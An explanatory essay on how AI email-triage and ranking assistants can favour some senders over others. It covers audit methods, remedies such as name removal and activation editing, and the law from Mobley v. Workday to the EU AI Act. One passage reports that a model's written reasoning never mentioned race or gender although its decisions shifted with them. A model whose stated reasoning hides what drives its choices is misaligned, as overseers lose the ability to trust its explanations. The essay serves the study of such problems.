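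Donated data can fill that gap. Volunteers could let researchers record which emails their assistant mentioned and which it left out. This would show how the product treats strangers in real inboxes. But real senders differ in what they ask for, so a difference in treatment between groups would only be a reason to investigate further. Volunteers may also differ from typical users, and their inboxes contain messages from people who never agreed to take part. Software on the volunteer's device could reduce this last problem by counting the messages there and sending researchers only the totals.

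The operator can run a much better test if it keeps logs. For each email, the log should record the model version, the full instructions, the order of the list, the score or rank, and whether the user ever saw the email. The operator can then replay a real day with one sender's name changed and everything else the same. This is a controlled experiment on the actual product, including any instruction to hide billing complaints or put large accounts first. If the log keeps only the final ranking, nobody can repeat the decision, especially after the supplier has withdrawn the old model. Full logs also contain private messages, so the operator needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

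Replaying a day shows whether a name matters, but not whether the assistant is missing urgent emails from everyone. To check for that, someone has to read a random sample of the emails it archived or ranked too low for anyone to see. The reader should judge each one without knowing its rank and, where possible, without seeing the sender's name. If none of 300 sampled emails is urgent, the agency can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. If 30 emails go unread on each of 20 working days, there could still be up to six urgent ones among them each month. Sampling more heavily from just below the cut-off finds mistakes faster, but the agency then has to give those emails less weight when it estimates the overall rate.

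Comparing groups this way takes much more reading. Suppose the agency identifies 100 urgent emails from each of two groups, and the assistant buried 15 from one and 20 from the other. That difference could easily be due to chance. The agency may also not know which group each tenant belongs to, and guessing from names will produce errors. Archived mail is therefore better for finding serious mistakes than for measuring small preferences, and the agency can still answer any urgent emails it finds in the sample.

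## What reduces unjustified preference, and what does the law require?

If the letting agency's audit shows that Lakisha's emails reach the top ten less often than Emily's, the easiest response is to delete the names before the model reads the emails.

### Hiding names

The insurance-claims audit by Huang and colleagues suggests that deleting a name can replace one preference with another. Six models assessed 1,388 claims for damaged vehicles, using a photograph and details of the vehicle and policy. The claim form's gender field had four options, each paired with a name: James for male, Mary for female, Alex for non-binary and Taylor for "not specified". The researchers ran every claim with and without the name, and with and without a written description of the accident.

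The table shows every significant gap in the average amount GPT-4o would have paid.

| | Name shown | Name removed |
|---|---|---|
| With a description | "Not specified" got $157 more than female and $142 more than non-binary | Non-binary got $236 more than male |
| Without a description | "Not specified" got $288 more than female, $242 more than non-binary and $147 more than male; male got $128 more than female | No significant gaps |

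Removing the name seems to have worked when there was no description. With a description, the advantage for "not specified" disappeared, but non-binary claimants now had an advantage over men. The gender field was still there, so removing the name took away only one of two cues.

This evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A gap can be significant in one condition and not in another even if its true size is the same, and Huang and colleagues warn that only a direct test of the difference between conditions could show that the names were responsible. They also used just one name per category, so GPT-4o may have reacted to something particular about "Taylor". In three of the six models, no condition showed a significant gap that removing names could reduce.

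Even after every field that mentions a group is deleted, the remaining text can reveal a person's group. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) took anonymous résumés and added one line saying the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White college of roughly similar standing in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, though race may not be the whole explanation because a college also signals prestige. In an email to a landlord, the clue might be a street, a church or a dialect, and the street can't be removed because the repair team needs it.

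Hiding names is still worthwhile where they are irrelevant, because it removes the most direct cue and has almost no downside. It suits the letting agency better than Tom, who wants his friends' messages first. His software could look up whether the sender is a contact and give the model that fact instead of the name. Either way, whoever runs the audit has to repeat it afterwards, testing other cues as well as names.

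### Telling the model to ignore the sender's group

An operator can also add text about fairness or discrimination law to the instructions. Karvonen and Marks tried four versions, from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles, and averaged the results. In a simple test where models decided whether to interview applicants, the gaps between those with Black names and those with White names were about two percentage points or less.

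The researchers then made the prompt more realistic by adding an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same anti-bias instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the employer was Meta. All of these gaps favoured Black applicants. The gender gaps favoured women and were generally smaller. The gaps were about as large after the researchers removed phrases praising diversity from Meta's text.

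Having the commercial models reason before answering removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This matters for triage because an assistant that picks ten emails out of 40 also works to a strict limit. The written reasoning didn't reveal the problem either. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's group changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

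All of these tests included an anti-bias instruction, so they show that instructions aren't enough on their own, though they may still help. In the hospital tests, too, models often reacted to details despite instructions to ignore them. An instruction is easy to add and probably worth including, but an operator should trust it only after testing it with the live system's full prompt.

### Editing the model's internal representations

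Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model itself. While a model processes text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Many concepts each correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, so moving an activation along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept.

To find a direction for race, the researchers fed the model invented scenarios about White and Black people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives the direction u. They then took the midpoint m between the two groups along that direction, and replaced each activation v with

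$$v' = v-(v\cdot u-m)\,u$$

Here v·u measures how far the activation lies along the race direction. Suppose the average is 4 for White names and 2 for Black names, so m is 3. An activation from Emily's email might measure 4.1 and one from Lakisha's 2.2. The edit moves both to 3 and leaves the parts of each activation at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers made this edit for race and gender, in every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

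In four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also shrank the gap between the colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction without using any colleges. This is good evidence that race explained part of that gap. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan that roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

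The edit made the models slightly less capable. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral Small 24B's score fell by 0.1 percentage points, and Gemma-3 12B's fell from 73.2% to 69.5%. In the tests without bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

An agency that rents a commercial model can't make this edit, because it has no access to the activations. It would have to run an open model or persuade the supplier to make the edit. The experiment covered only hiring, two races and two genders, so a housing office can't infer from it whether the method works for dialect or disability. A hospital would need to be careful, since a patient's sex sometimes matters. Further training on the task, which made the children's hospital model much steadier, may suit a hospital better because the model can learn from the examples when a detail is relevant.

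### Changing how the office uses the ranking

The remaining remedies don't require access to the model. Most of the evidence for them is indirect, but simple arithmetic shows what each can and can't do.

Averaging a model's rankings over several list orders reduces position bias. Running the list forwards and then backwards isn't always enough, because a model that favours both ends will favour the first and last messages both times. With 40 messages, it is better to move the first ten to the end after each run until every message has appeared once in each quarter of the list. This takes four requests instead of one. Averaging doesn't reduce a preference for a name, because the name stays with the message in every order.

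Translating every message into one language before scoring should make the scores more comparable, but the translation can drop an important detail. The office could score both the original and the translation and use the higher urgency score. Suppose the assistant misses 20% of urgent messages in Somali and 20% of their translations. Using both scores would reduce the misses to 4% if the errors are independent, but the rate would stay at 20% if the assistant misses the same messages both times. False alarms would also increase, possibly from 10% of routine messages to 19%.

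Choosing among near-equal requests by lottery does not, on average, remedy bias. Suppose an email normally needs a score of 73 to be read. Under a lottery, emails scoring 75 or more are always read, and those scoring 71 to 74 have an even chance. Now suppose a sender's name lowers her score by one point. Without the lottery, only an email that deserved 73 loses its place. With the lottery, an email that deserved 75 has an even chance instead of a guaranteed reading, and one that deserved 71 has no chance instead of an even one. If these scores are equally common, senders with such names lose the same number of places either way.

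The lottery spreads the loss among senders. If Rosa writes every week and her emails always score 72 instead of 73, nobody reads them under the ordinary rule, but the landlord reads about half of them under the lottery. The lottery also stops ten offices that use the same model from all ignoring the same person. The office should run the same inbox twice, use the variation in scores to set the range the lottery covers, and keep emergencies out of the lottery.

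Reserving some of the top ten places for people the user doesn't know makes their messages more likely to be read. Suppose 15 of the 40 messages come from strangers, and the assistant usually puts one of them in the top ten. Reserving three places raises a stranger's average chance of being read from 7% to 20%, while the chance for people the user knows falls from 36% to 28%. Because the rule depends on acquaintance rather than race, it avoids the legal trouble that a racial quota would cause. But many strangers are selling something, and the model still selects which strangers get the places, so any preference for certain names remains.

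Reading a random sample of low-ranked messages helps with auditing and can also help some of the people who sent them. If staff spend a few minutes each day reading three of the 30 low-ranked messages, a message that stays in the pool for five days has a 41% chance of being read (1 − 0.9⁵). That is a poor chance for someone who loses her flat on Friday, so sampling can't replace a good ranking.

Of all these measures, notice may do the most good for the least effort. An office could use an automatic reply to tell senders that software sorts the inbox, and give them a phone number to use if nobody has answered within two days. Amina would then know that silence isn't a refusal. An appeal is only useful if it reaches a person, since the same model would probably repeat its mistake. Appeals also favour people with the time and confidence to complain, so an office that relies on them will hear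 least often from some of the people it has treated badly.

### Paying a deposit to be read

Another proposal puts some of the burden on senders by letting them attach a deposit to a message. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of up to 16,000 AI agents that sent each other requests. Recipients read messages with deposits first. The sender got the deposit back if the recipient read and answered the message, and otherwise lost it.

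In one test, an agent had to find others who shared an interest while junk messages flooded every inbox. Recipients who read messages in order of arrival found none of the relevant requests. With deposits, the searching agent reached about 60% of the agents it needed, whether the group had 1,000 members or 16,000. This comparison favors deposits because the researchers added enough junk to make reading in order of arrival fail completely, and none of the junk carried a deposit.

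The rule became much less reliable when that last assumption was relaxed. If junk senders paid the same deposit as everyone else, the rule amounted to reading messages in order of arrival, and if they paid double, genuine requests went unread. In another test, eight of the competing messages in a batch of 32 carried deposits. A recipient with time to read 16 messages always found the one that mattered, but a recipient with time for only four found it less than half the time. A model that chose from one-line descriptions found it 77% of the time but used much more computation.

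One objection to deposits is that they favour the rich. A $5 deposit is trivial for a software company but may be a day's food for Amina. Refunding it doesn't solve the problem, because she needs the money up front and loses it if nobody answers. If 30% of her messages go unanswered, she loses an average of $1.50 per message, and she loses deposits most often at the offices least likely to answer her. Sreedhar and colleagues don't discuss inequality, but they concede that a deposit shows willingness to pay, not that a request is useful.

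An alternative is to give every sender a few free priority marks a month, which they lose if they misuse them. That removes the advantage of wealth, but someone then has to stop people from collecting extra marks under fake names. A small deposit from strangers might be a tolerable way for Tom to deter advertisers, but a housing office should not charge people to report that they are about to become homeless.

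### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known case on whether an AI ranking system discriminated against the people it ranked, but no US court has yet ruled on that question in the case. Workday sells recruiting software, and its AI features can compare applicants with a job advertisement. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, alleging that these features discriminated by race, age and disability. According to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, the four people over 40 who joined him had each applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and received almost nothing but rejections, without interviews.

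Workday's main defence is that employers make the decisions. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that she relied heavily on how much of the decision the software appeared to automate. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants could join. The common policy she identified, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), was the use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants", and those verbs would describe most triage.

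The ruling of June 22, 2026 extended the case to California law. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Lin rejected Workday's argument that state law didn't protect applicants who lived and applied outside California. She did so because Workday allegedly screened them from its headquarters there. Her reasoning on liability matters more for other suppliers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that a company acting for an employer in California is liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not the employer is liable too.

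Lin also allowed a claim that the software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out because of them. The claim concerns proxies, but she decided only that an earlier order had let the plaintiff add it. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to bring it. At this stage, a judge asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at qualifications.

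Three other rulings from 2026 affect such cases. In March, Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination covers job applicants as well as employees, according to HR Dive. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In May, another judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). A company can thus audit its own system and keep the results from the people it ranked, which is a strong reason for laws to require that audits be made public.

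On November 10, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify wider classes that could include millions. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). That may be true, but applicants have no way to find out, so a rule that required such proof at the start would protect any system that ranks people without telling them.

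Workday also argues that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because people who join such a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. A fair comparison would need the rejection rates of all applicants. A better argument for Workday is that the three disputed features are harder to treat as one policy because they came from two companies and each employer configures them separately. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

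### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers in the city to use an automated tool to make or substantially assist a hiring or promotion decision only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

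The audit reports impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool, although other laws still apply. The law also leaves out age and disability, two of the main grounds in the Workday case.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement. Employers can also skip the bias audit by deciding that their tool doesn't "substantially assist" a decision. Because people follow biased recommendations so closely, many tools that only advise should probably be audited too.

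Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their purpose, and its Annex III lists several kinds of triage as high-risk. These include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, and deciding, on behalf of public authorities, who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The list also includes systems that classify emergency calls, set priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triage emergency patients.

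Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Gao and colleagues summarise the requirements for recruitment tools as conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring. Organisations that use the systems must tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them, and anyone significantly affected by such a decision can ask for an explanation.

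The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the uses listed in Annex III. Operators should check the amended text for the date that applies to their system.

A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task, and the Act's preamble gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example. Labelling an email "repairs" or "billing" would probably qualify. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so software that scores applicants would be much less likely to qualify.

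In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision under EU data protection law if a lender relies on it heavily. A ranking that determines which claims staff read at all seems similar, although the court has not decided that question. The ruling makes it riskier for a housing office to argue that its assistant decides only the order in which staff read claims, and not who is eligible.

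### Private inboxes and public offices

These rules mostly don't apply to Tom's inbox. Discrimination laws mostly govern particular relationships, such as those between employers and applicants or landlords and tenants, and Tom has no such relationship with strangers who write to him. The AI Act's duties for users don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include personal email. There is good reason for this, since few people would want a regulator to check whose messages they answer. But the maker of an assistant used by millions also has no specific duty to test how it treats strangers' names, and no single user can detect a small preference.

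The protection depends on what Tom uses the assistant for, not on which product it is. If he advertises a job at his company and uses the same assistant to sort the replies, the law on hiring can apply. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties. The US Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in services connected with a rental, so ranking Lakisha's repair requests below Emily's because of race could be unlawful, even though the letting agency considers the assistant an email tool.

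Public offices have wider duties. In the US, the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds state and local agencies, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. A private person who sues under either one must generally prove that the discrimination was intentional, which is hard if the preference came from a model's training and nobody at the office knew about it.

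British law deals better with authorities that don't know whether their systems are biased, because it requires them to actively consider how their policies affect people of different races, sexes and other protected groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never properly checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant didn't have to prove that the software was biased. By the same reasoning, a British public housing office that installed a triage assistant without testing it could be in breach before anyone found that the assistant treated groups unequally.

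Even so, most legal protection applies only once an office has made a decision. Since *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, a US welfare office has had to offer a hearing before it cuts off someone's benefits, but that doesn't help a person whose request nobody has opened. Deadlines help more. Offices that handle US food assistance must generally decide an application within 30 days, or seven for some of the poorest households, wherever the software has put it in the queue. But the deadline runs from a formal application, and an email like Amina's, which asks for any help the office can give, may not count as one.
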